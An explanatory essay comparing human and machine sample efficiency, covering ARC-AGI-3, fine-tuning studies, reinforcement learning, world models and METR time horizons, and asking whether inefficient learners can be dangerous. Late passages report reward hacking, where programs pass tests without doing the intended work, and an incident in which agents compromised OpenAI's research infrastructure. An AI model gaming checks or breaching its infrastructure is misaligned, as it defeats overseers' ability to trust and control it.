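GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In its reasoning, it described each game in compact logical rules, as the programs in Zeng and colleagues' harness did, and made up its own shorthand for the rules. The best offline entry to the 2026 contest scored 72.56%.

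For short games with simple pictures, a model can now learn the rules from no more experience than a person needs, but it uses far more computation. Running the 55 games cost $19,000, or about $340 each, while a person finishes a game in 20 minutes or less. The scoring ignores thinking between moves, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, so a model can consider thousands of possibilities before each action without penalty. As in pretraining, extra compute makes up for limited data, and here it makes up for enough to match people. Developers could also have trained their models on invented games modelled on the public set, and nobody outside the companies can rule that out.

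#### A test of sight?

ARC's designers limit the puzzles to what they call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and some things pursue goals. People already have this knowledge when they take the test, and they also see the puzzles as images. A person sees a red square inside a blue frame, while a language model often receives the grid as 4,096 numbers. Few people would score well if they had to read the puzzles in that form.

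*ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, a 2025 paper by Keya Hu and colleagues at MIT, supports this objection. They treated the grids as images and trained a small vision network from scratch on ARC puzzles, moving and rescaling the grids to teach it that a pattern stays the same wherever it appears. The network scored 60.4% on version 1, close to their figure for an average person, without any training on text. The title of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* likewise attributes success on version 3 to perception rather than planning.

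If that is right, low scores in earlier years exaggerated how badly models learn, because the models also had trouble perceiving the grids. It also follows that high scores do not show a general ability to learn, since a better way of presenting the grids may account for some of the gain. Small networks trained from scratch are informative because they have little prior knowledge. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half on a single gaming chip. It scored 44% on version 1 but only 7% on version 2. By December 2026 another such network, with 76 million parameters, had reached 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard. That is still far below the language models, but it shows that a network can learn to solve some of these puzzles without a vast corpus.

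### Learning that lasts

To give a model a lasting skill, developers have to change its parameters, usually by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, compared people with fine-tuned models on identical material. They invented a ranking of Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents by chess skill. The learners saw only true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, always with the names in the same order, and were told the right answer after each one. In the test, they had to reverse what they had learned (if Lincoln is better than Einstein, Einstein is worse than Lincoln) and combine several facts.

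Han and McClelland recruited 72 people and kept the 54 who had learned the original statements well. They also tested three open models with about 70 billion parameters each. The ranges in the last column cover two versions of the ranking, one of which went against the expectation that Einstein would beat Presley.

| Learner | Repetitions to reach 90% on the original statements | Accuracy on the whole test |
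|---|---|---|
| Models learning in context | 2 | between the other two |
| People | 10 | 86–90% |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 73–79% |

Fine-tuning took three and a half times as many repetitions as people needed, a much smaller gap than in earlier comparisons. The more serious failure was that the models did no better than guessing when the names were reversed, even though they remembered every statement perfectly, better than the people did.

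The most successful people worked out the full ranking in their heads while still learning, without being asked. They scored about ten points higher than those who memorised each fact separately. One of the models had not worked out the ranking itself but could reason from it, and answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland wrote it into the prompt.

The study tested only models from 2024 and fine-tuned a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Different settings might also have changed the speed of learning. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same pattern in a separate study, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). Models generally handled reversals and simple deductions better when the information was in the prompt than when the same information was in the fine-tuning data. Exceptions included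 cases where the reversed facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They put the facts in the model's prompt, had it write out what followed from them, and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Models trained on the enlarged set generalised better. The method requires more computation but no new facts, and it resembles how the successful volunteers turned eight statements into one ranking. At least part of the gap in lasting learning therefore comes from training models on facts that a person would have thought through first.

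### The price of one more skill

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that a model needs hundreds of experts and a great many attempts at every practice task to learn each new skill. He points to data companies' job listings for specialists just to turn old documents into polished Word files, and to an industry that already earns billions of dollars a year from such work.

The number of attempts follows partly from how little each one teaches. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a checker marks the answer right or wrong. If the chance of success is p, the mark carries on average

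$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

which is never more than one bit and is much less for a hard task.

| Chance of success | Information from one mark |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

The solutions that companies pay experts to write carry information in every token. At the four bits per token used earlier for English, a 1,000-token solution contains 4,000 bits. Even if the model could already predict nine tenths of that, the remaining 400 bits would be as much information as the pass-or-fail marks from about 5,000 attempts at a task with a 1% success rate.

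Nor does a mark identify the step that went wrong. A common method, GRPO, has the model make a group of attempts at one problem and compares each reward r with the group's average μ, divided by the spread σ:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If two attempts in eight succeed, each success gets a score of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, and training makes every token in an attempt more or less likely according to that score. Training therefore discourages a good step in a failed attempt along with the error that followed it. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. A student who gets a problem wrong, by contrast, can read the solution and find the line where they went wrong.

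A result in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Yiping Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts against Patel's view. Wang's team trained a small language model for mathematics, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on a single problem. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,200 problems produced the same score.

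The model attempted that one problem many times during training, however, and had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) gave random rewards to a larger model from the same family, and its score rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so training must have brought out a way of working that the model already had.

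These results are compatible with Patel's because selecting an existing habit takes far less information than building up missing knowledge. Ten bits are enough to pick one of about a thousand habits, so a few informative rewards can be enough. Reinforcement learning is efficient at this kind of selection but very inefficient at building up missing knowledge, because rewards provide so little information. The hundreds of experts are there to help build up that knowledge.

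Patel's figure still measures how much data companies buy, which may be more than the minimum they need. They want reliability across every kind of contract or spreadsheet, and a junior lawyer also needs years of supervised practice to reach it. No published experiment has compared how much training people and a pretrained model need when given the same course in an unfamiliar profession, so "hundreds" may overstate the gap in the additional data each needs.

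Developers might also avoid training each skill separately by training a model to learn from its prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on about 23,600 translation exercises in 11 languages and dialects. Each prompt included dictionary entries, similar sentences and often passages of grammar. One copy learned by imitating the correct translations, and the other by reinforcement learning with the chrF score as its reward, which is graded and so carries more information than a pass or fail. They then tested both copies on languages from families outside the training set, again with reference material in the prompt.

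| Training | Trained dialects of Romansh | Kalamang | Average of five unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 26 | 18 |
| Imitation | 60 | 29 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 35 | 27 |

Imitation taught the model the training languages better than reinforcement learning did, but made it worse at most other languages. Reinforcement learning improved the model's use of the reference material it was given, and this skill transferred to languages it had not been trained on. The gain was modest, and on Kalamang the small model still scored more than 20 points below the linguist.

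## What might make human learning efficient

Training a model to make better use of a grammar book is one way to speed up learning itself. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have proposed several others to explain how people learn from so little, and any of them could be the missing ingredient in premise 3. An explanation can be right about people and still not help engineers, so the best test is to add the proposed ingredient to a machine and see whether the machine needs less data.

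### Inborn knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that infants start with "core knowledge", separate systems for thinking about objects, agents, number and space. Infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing, and agents to pursue goals efficiently, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*. Psychologists infer these expectations mostly from how long infants look at impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes.

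The evidence about number is the hardest to explain by learning. *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* notes that babies a few hours old prefer to look at a group of objects whose number matches a sequence of sounds, and that fish and insects have similar abilities. Expectations about objects are easier to explain by learning, since a two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at things.

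Most machine tests concern objects. The network in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022) was trained on about 28 hours of video of simple scenes, which software had already divided into separate objects. It learned to react to impossible events, and versions without this division did much worse. But in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used a network without built-in objects, V-JEPA, which follows LeCun's method of predicting an abstract description of the hidden parts of a video. On one test that paired possible videos with impossible ones, its predictions were worse for the impossible video 98% of the time. A version trained on only 128 hours of video still did better than chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge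 doesn't have to be hardwired.

That conclusion now looks too strong. The network scored only 62% and 66% on two other tests. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tried networks of the same family on a harder test, with moving cameras and realistic shadows.

| Learner | Training video | Score (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from cameras on three children's heads | 50% |
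| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours, mixed | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

Training on thousands of times more video made no difference. Su and colleagues suspect that a learner also needs information about its own movements, which the videos don't include.

A different design got much more from children's videos. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pairs of frames less than half a second apart. The network was given the whole first frame and a random 10% of the second, and had to predict the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network learns to use the visible patches of the second to infer what moved. The researchers can then change the input and see how the prediction changes. To find the edges of a cup, for example, they shift one small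 patch of the cup and see which other pixels the network moves along with it.

A network trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children was nearly perfect at most short physics problems, such as predicting what happens to an object when a hand pulls away its support. V-JEPA 2 did much worse after training on the same video. On most tasks, training the first network on 132 hours from a single child, or 11 days of waking life, worked about as well as training it on all 868. The problems did not test whether the network understood that objects keep existing out of sight, which is the classic test of core knowledge.

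Aw and colleagues distinguish inborn content, such as the concept of an object, from inborn machinery for learning. Their network started with no concept of an object, but the researchers wrote its procedure for finding objects. That procedure relies on the principle that the parts of an object move together, which is close to what Spelke thinks infants are born knowing. A small amount of the right structure seems to greatly reduce the data needed for learning in vision, but this experiment doesn't show whether that structure has to include knowledge.

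### Building theories from parts

Another explanation is that people don't store examples so much as work out what produced them. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), using handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Their system treats each character as a small program for drawing it, which specifies the strokes, the simpler movements that make up each stroke, and how the strokes join. Given one image, the system searches for likely programs:

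$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{image}) \propto P(\text{image} \mid \text{program}) \times P(\text{program})$$

The first term on the right favours programs that would produce something like the image, and the second favours programs that resemble the way people usually draw.

The system saw one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% for the best neural network in the study. However, the system had used recordings of pen strokes from 30 other alphabets to learn how people usually draw characters, while the networks had only images.

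*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* discusses the possibility that human learning needs only quick adjustments on top of visual features the brain has already learned. In one test of that idea with fewer than ten examples, people still learned new objects faster than the strongest networks.

Tsividis and colleagues applied the theory-building approach to games. Their program, EMPA, describes a game as a list of rules covering how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how to win or lose. It looks for the list that best explains what has happened so far and uses that list to plan. With only ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible lists. But if each observation ruled out half of those remaining, it would take only

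$$\log_2(3.6 \times 10^{37}) \approx 125$$

observations to find the right one. Real observations are less informative than that, but this shows how a learner with the right kind of hypotheses could master a game in a few hundred moves.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games that showed every object as a plain coloured block. They measured efficiency by combining the share of levels won with the number of steps taken. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 games, and it did better than them on about two thirds of all the games. An Atari-style agent was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

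EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and the games were written in the same language as its hypotheses, so the true rules were nearly always among those it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in a world that matches the program's concepts less well.

Judging by recent language models, researchers may not need to build such concepts in by hand. GPT-6 Astra wrote compact rules for the ARC-AGI-3 games that served much the same purpose as EMPA's lists. It evidently learned its concepts in training, which took vastly more text than anyone reads. Theory-building in large models therefore saves data only within a session, and it takes a lot of compute.

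### Learning to learn

A learner can also get its priors by practising on many related tasks, which developers call meta-learning. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* explains that training a network on a wide mixture of tasks in effect gives it a prior over what the next task will be like.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used meta-learning to answer a 1988 criticism by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They had argued that neural networks cannot combine known parts systematically, the way a child who learns "skip" immediately understands "skip backwards". Lake and Baroni taught 25 people an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three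 red circles. The participants studied 14 examples and then interpreted new phrases.

The network was an ordinary transformer with 1.4 million parameters. It was trained on 100,000 invented languages, each with its own examples and questions. Its parameters were then held fixed for the test language.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| New phrases interpreted correctly | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Phrases with longer answers than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |

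It even made some of the same kinds of mistake, though only because the researchers had mixed such mistakes into its training.

Meta-learning reduced the error rate from 99% to 0.2% on a standard test of using a new verb in combinations, but the error rate was 100% on sentences longer than those in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, and that it won't by itself let a network handle other kinds of tasks.

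The network needed only 14 examples of the test language because it had already been trained on a million questions about other languages. People also bring years of practice, but they have done far fewer exercises in decoding invented languages. Meta-learning moves most of the data to an earlier stage, which is still useful when that stage happens only once. It is also the only candidate that already works in every large language model, since pretraining produces in-context learning. Meta-learning would also fit Frank's finding that children's word learning accelerates, but so would maturing memory.

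### Choosing what to learn from

A baby chooses where to look, whereas a language model in pretraining processes whatever text comes next. Choosing well can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees. Finding its melting point to within one degree takes about 200 tests on average if the temperatures are random, but seven if each test is at the middle of the remaining range.

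Infants seem to choose informative data. When Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy that appeared to pass through a wall, the infants later banged it on the table, while those who had seen a toy float in mid-air tended to drop it. *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025) describes a study of 144 babies who watched familiar and new animated animals. The babies looked longer at the new ones, and their looking times matched a model of a rational explorer.

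Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, regards childhood as a period for this kind of exploration. She returns to the contrast with machines in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), which uses stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. Laura Schulz of MIT makes a similar point about the goals children invent, such as putting clothespins on a cat, which she says nobody has ever told a toddler to do.

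Machines benefit from curiosity too, but less than the melting-point example might suggest. Agent57, a DeepMind system from 2020, earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games, including some where random play almost never scores. But it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or more than 40 years of play, per game. Steven Kapturowski and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, reduced this to 390 million frames, which is still about 75 days. Rewarding novelty gets an agent to places it would otherwise never find, but many new things teach it nothing useful. EMPA explores more selectively. It plans ways to bring together kinds of objects it has never seen touch, because its theory of the game has gaps there.

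A child's surroundings may also help determine which examples the child learns from. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) finds an advantage in seeing the same few individual objects again and again, as infants do, whereas engineers usually look for variety in a dataset.

### Learning from other people

Infants can learn a word from a single exposure and still know it a week later, according to *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026). They benefit from assuming, for example, that a new word names a whole object and not its handle, and from the speaker's gaze, which shows which object the word refers to. Eye contact and a wave may also signal that a lesson is coming. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* discusses the theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that such cues lead infants to treat what they are shown as general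 knowledge, so they can learn about a whole category from one demonstration.

Teaching can also narrow what children learn. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz et al., 2011) found that preschoolers taught one function of a toy by an adult discovered fewer of its other functions than children who explored it without a lesson.

A recent framework in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, by Caroline Rowland, Gert Westermann, Padraic Monaghan and others, combines social learning with exploration. According to Lancaster University's summary, *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, children learn language faster than AI because of how they learn, not how much information they receive. They match up what they see, hear and touch, and they create new opportunities to learn as they begin to point and crawl. The university adds that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need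 92,000 years. At Frank's average rate, a person would receive about 620 billion words in that time, which is the same order of magnitude as GPT-3's corpus but far smaller than the corpora of 2026. The framework is based on existing studies and does not test whether a machine that learned this way would need less data.

The closest machine equivalent of teaching is distillation, in which one network is trained on another's outputs. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean tested it on speech recognition in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

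| What the network learned from | Accuracy on new speech |
|---|---|
| All the recordings, with the correct labels | 58.9% |
| 3% of the recordings, with the correct labels | 44.5% |
| 3% of the recordings, with a teacher network's probabilities | 57.0% |

With a teacher network, the student network needed about a thirtieth of the data to do almost as well. The teacher had learned from all the recordings, so the two networks together saved no data. The same is true of people, who can learn calculus in a year because others spent centuries working it out.

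Distillation also works at scale, and it can save compute. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared two ways of improving a small model's mathematics. With reinforcement learning, the small model scored 67.6% on a competition test after 17,920 hours of chip time. When a larger model instead graded every token of the small model's own attempts, the small model scored 74.4% after 1,800 hours. This method needs a teacher that already has the skill, so it does not explain how the teacher acquired it.

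### Replay and imagined practice

When a rat runs along a track, neurons in its hippocampus fire in sequence as it passes each place. When it stops to rest, the same neurons often repeat the sequence in a fraction of a second, sometimes in reverse, as David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported in 2006. Other researchers have interrupted this replay and found that rats then learn mazes more slowly. Replay lets an animal learn more than once from the same experience, and a similar process may help it plan.

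Both methods helped EfficientZero V2 learn Atari games from two hours of play. Minecraft is a harder test because the player gathers materials and makes tools in a large three-dimensional world. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the first agent to learn to find diamonds from scratch without human examples. The agent learned a model of the game and practised inside it. Every copy found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. Agents with larger networks needed fewer steps.

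*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the real game. It first learned to predict the next frames from the player's actions, then to imitate the players, and finally improved by reinforcement learning in games simulated entirely by its own predictions. When tested in the real game, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of hour-long attempts, made an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An earlier OpenAI agent, trained on about 100 times as much video, seldom got past making sticks.

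Imagined practice doesn't account for all of that hundredfold saving. The OpenAI agent learned from YouTube videos in which software had guessed the players' key presses, while Dreamer 4 had recordings of the real ones. An agent trained only to imitate those recordings also beat the OpenAI agent. Practice in the model raised success rates further, most of all for the hardest items. A fixed list of prompts also guided Dreamer 4 through the intermediate steps to a diamond.

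Another result from the same study may matter more for learning in general, because most video of the world does not record what anyone's muscles were doing. Hafner and colleagues gave the network key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video. It predicted the effects of actions 85% as well as it did with all the key presses by one measure of image quality, and 100% as well by another. When it had key presses from only one region of the game, it could still largely predict their effects in two other regions that looked completely different.

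This greatly reduces the data needed for a complicated game, but the agent still compares poorly with people. The recordings amount to more than a year of full-time play, and the agent still failed 99% of the time at something experienced players do routinely. Training used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips. The model keeps a scene consistent for only about ten seconds, whereas people can plan days ahead.

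### Inborn rewards

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, thinks AI researchers have paid too little attention to what the brain is trying to learn. Engineers usually train a network on one simple goal, such as predicting the next token. In a December 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he offered a "personal hunch" that evolution has given different parts of the brain many specific goals, which become active at different stages of development. He and two colleagues had explored the idea in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), noting that the brain has enough different signalling chemicals to deliver many separate rewards.

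Suppose a task takes 20 steps with two options at each, and reward comes only at the end, if every choice was correct. A learner choosing at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. If it also gets a small reward for each correct step, it can learn the steps one at a time and succeed within about 20 attempts.

Evolution could not have foreseen most of what people now need to learn. Marblestone's answer to this difficulty comes from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a steering subsystem of inborn reactions and a learning subsystem. Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem makes up about 96% of the brain, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). For example, the steering subsystem might make a person flinch at any small dark thing that scuttles towards them. Part of the learning subsystem then learns to predict the flinch. Because this part has access to everything else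 the person knows, it soon reacts to the word "spider" too, and a crude inborn reaction becomes attached to a learned concept.

Animals have inborn guides of this kind. Newly hatched chicks prefer to approach anything shaped like a head and neck, then learn to recognise their own mother. A list of such preferences would fit easily into the genome. The prompts that guided Dreamer 4 to a diamond show that intermediate goals help, but people wrote them for that one task. Nobody has given a network a broad set of human-like drives and measured whether it learns unrelated skills from less data. Byrnes himself attributes the efficiency gap mostly to the learning algorithm and studies the steering subsystem mainly for what it might teach about giving AI good motives.

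### A better learning rule

Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter slightly according to how much it contributed to an error. To calculate these contributions, the computer sends error signals backwards through the connections that carried the original signals forwards. Neuroscientists have not found a mechanism in the brain that clearly does this, so the brain may use a different learning rule, and perhaps a better one.

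Some connections in the brain can change fast. Katie Bittner and colleagues (2017) found that a single burst of activity can make a neuron in a mouse's hippocampus respond to a particular place from then on. The burst strengthens connections active several seconds before or after it. But a computer can easily store something after one exposure by keeping an exact copy. It is much harder to change a network's parameters after one exposure so that the network generalises well and retains what it learned earlier.

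In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), Yuhang Song and colleagues propose a learning rule that might use examples more efficiently than backpropagation. The network first settles into the activity that learning should produce, then changes its connections to make that activity more likely. In simulations, small networks using this rule learned some tasks from fewer examples and forgot less of what they had learned earlier. Settling takes extra computation, and nobody has shown the same advantage in a large language model.

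*AXIOM* (2025), from the company Verses, also drops gradient descent. It updates its model by approximate Bayesian inference after every frame, and adds a new kind of object or motion whenever the existing ones don't fit the data. It learned ten simple games within 10,000 steps each, and did better than standard deep learning agents given the same amount of play. But the program starts with assumptions about moving objects, and the company designed the games around moving objects, so the result doesn't show how much of the efficiency comes from the learning rule. The researchers have not yet tried it on complicated tasks.

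At large scale, the improvements to the learning rule have been changes to gradient descent. Muon, a newer method of calculating the weight updates, trains language models with about half the compute of the usual method, according to *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). If model size and data shrink by the same proportion, halving the compute reduces the data needed by about 30%. A better learning rule is the candidate explanation with the weakest evidence from machines, but it is also the hardest to rule out, because nobody can test a rule that hasn't been discovered.

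### One ingredient or several

The best evidence on whether one ingredient could be enough comes from removing parts of EMPA. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its targeted exploration with occasional random moves, it failed completely at many games. Removing parts of its planning also made it fail, even though its concepts of objects and rules were intact. These reduced versions failed about as often as the Atari-style agent. In these games, good concepts were of little use without a way to collect the right data and plan with the results.

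Language models also acquired their abilities in stages. Pretraining produced in-context learning, reinforcement learning produced long chains of reasoning, and better harnesses let models keep track of what they had tried. Each of these corresponds roughly to a candidate on the list, and together they let models learn short games as well as people do. So for learning within a session, the evidence favors an explanation based on several known parts over one based on a single missing ingredient.

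The evidence is much weaker for learning that lasts. Developers don't yet know how to combine these parts in a system that learns from raw experience and keeps what it learns, and the method for combining them could itself be what is missing. Byrnes would add that one learning algorithm in the cortex may produce most of the brain's abilities, and that these may look like separate parts only because psychologists study them separately.

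These mechanisms also differ in what they require. Planning, imagined practice and long reasoning save data by using more compute, and meta-learning needs a lot of practice in advance. Distillation and a better learning rule could save both data and compute, but distillation depends on a teacher.

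## Whether inefficient learners can become dangerous

Even if nobody combines these mechanisms into one efficient learner, developers can make an inefficient model competent by training it on an enormous amount of data. Premise 4 fails if that competence is enough to make the model dangerous.

### Paying for training once

A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as the available chips allow, whereas a person can use a skill only within one working life. Running more copies spreads the one-off cost of training across them, which economists call amortisation.

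Suppose it costs $50,000 to train a person in some skill, which they then use five times a day, 200 days a year, for ten years. They use it 10,000 times, so the training costs $5 per use. Now suppose training a model in the same skill costs $50 million, a thousand times as much, and a million copies of the model each use it five times a day.

| Time in use | Total uses | Training cost per use |
|---|---|---|
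| 2 days | 10 million | $5 |
| 20 days | 100 million | 50 cents |
| 200 days | 1 billion | 5 cents |

The model matches the person after two days and is a hundred times cheaper after 200. In general,

$$\text{cost per use} = \frac{C}{n} + r$$

where C is the cost of training, n is the number of uses and r is the cost of the compute for one use. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, and the amount of data that training took stops mattering to the price.

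Dwarkesh Patel imagines a person who has to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, because they could still work on only one project at a time. A model can be trained on all that code once and then work on any number of projects at the same time.

This calculation depends on spreading the cost of training over many uses. If only one company needs the skill and uses it 100,000 times, training costs $500 per use. Knoche therefore expects people to keep doing work that changes faster than developers can train models for it, as long as automating that work costs more than the wages it would save.

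The cost of training a model in a dangerous skill is also spread over every later use of the skill, and often nobody has to pay for that training separately. For example, a company that trains a model to write and repair software also trains it to find flaws in other people's software.

### Data that machines make themselves

Developers don't always need people to supply training data. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. The rules of chess determine who won a game, tests can show whether a program works, and software such as Lean can check a formal proof. Developers can have a model produce many answers, keep the ones that pass, and train the model on those.

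If the model has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will solve the problem at least once in a thousand attempts 63% of the time. A thousand attempts at each of a thousand such problems would yield about a thousand correct answers. If training on those raises the chance to 1%, the next round will yield about ten thousand. But if the chance starts at one in 100,000, a thousand attempts at each problem will solve only about 1% of the problems, so the model will have few correct answers to train on and will hardly improve.

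In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns almost nothing from the results. Equal opponents each win about half the time, which is when a win or a loss carries the most information. Self-play can therefore take a program from random moves to expert play without any human games.

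Rewarding a model for work that passes a check trains it well only if the check is accurate. A program can pass its tests without doing what its author wanted, and training will still reward the model that wrote it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looks for such "reward hacks" in its own tests by having software flag suspicious runs and people review them. Training is also slower when each check takes months or requires a laboratory, as in much of biology.

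### Competence without efficiency

METR measures competence by the length of the tasks a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff pay skilled people to do each task, record how long they take, and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simplified form,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as t increases. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model spends on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

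In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Sample efficiency has recently improved far more slowly in small experiments that hold the data fixed.

The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), finds that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changes the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long tasks are especially hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by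 METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), cites an estimate of about 12 hours for one model on an older set of tasks, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The early part of METR's trend may exaggerate progress, but this flat stretch cannot explain the recent part of the trend.

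Models have also produced new research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model working with one researcher, took 60 hours to find a way to halve HAWK's effective key strength, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

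On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch, of mathematical results by an internal model, many with formal proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. That is a small number of failures for a release of this size.

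In its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI also estimated how often agents working on its own research finished delegated tasks without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of this improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from better models. Performance also varies widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

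Inefficient learners have already caused at least one serious security incident. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company shut down part of its training system and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it tightened security again after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. These events show that some dangers do not depend on human-like sample efficiency, though they do not show that an inefficient learner could defeat determined human opposition.

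### What the tests leave out

Sceptics can accept all of these results and still defend premise 4. Software, mathematics and cryptography have plenty of training data and answers that are easy to check, so inefficient learning should work best there. METR's tasks are self-contained and usually have clear criteria for success. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do.

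Some of METR's newer tests call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

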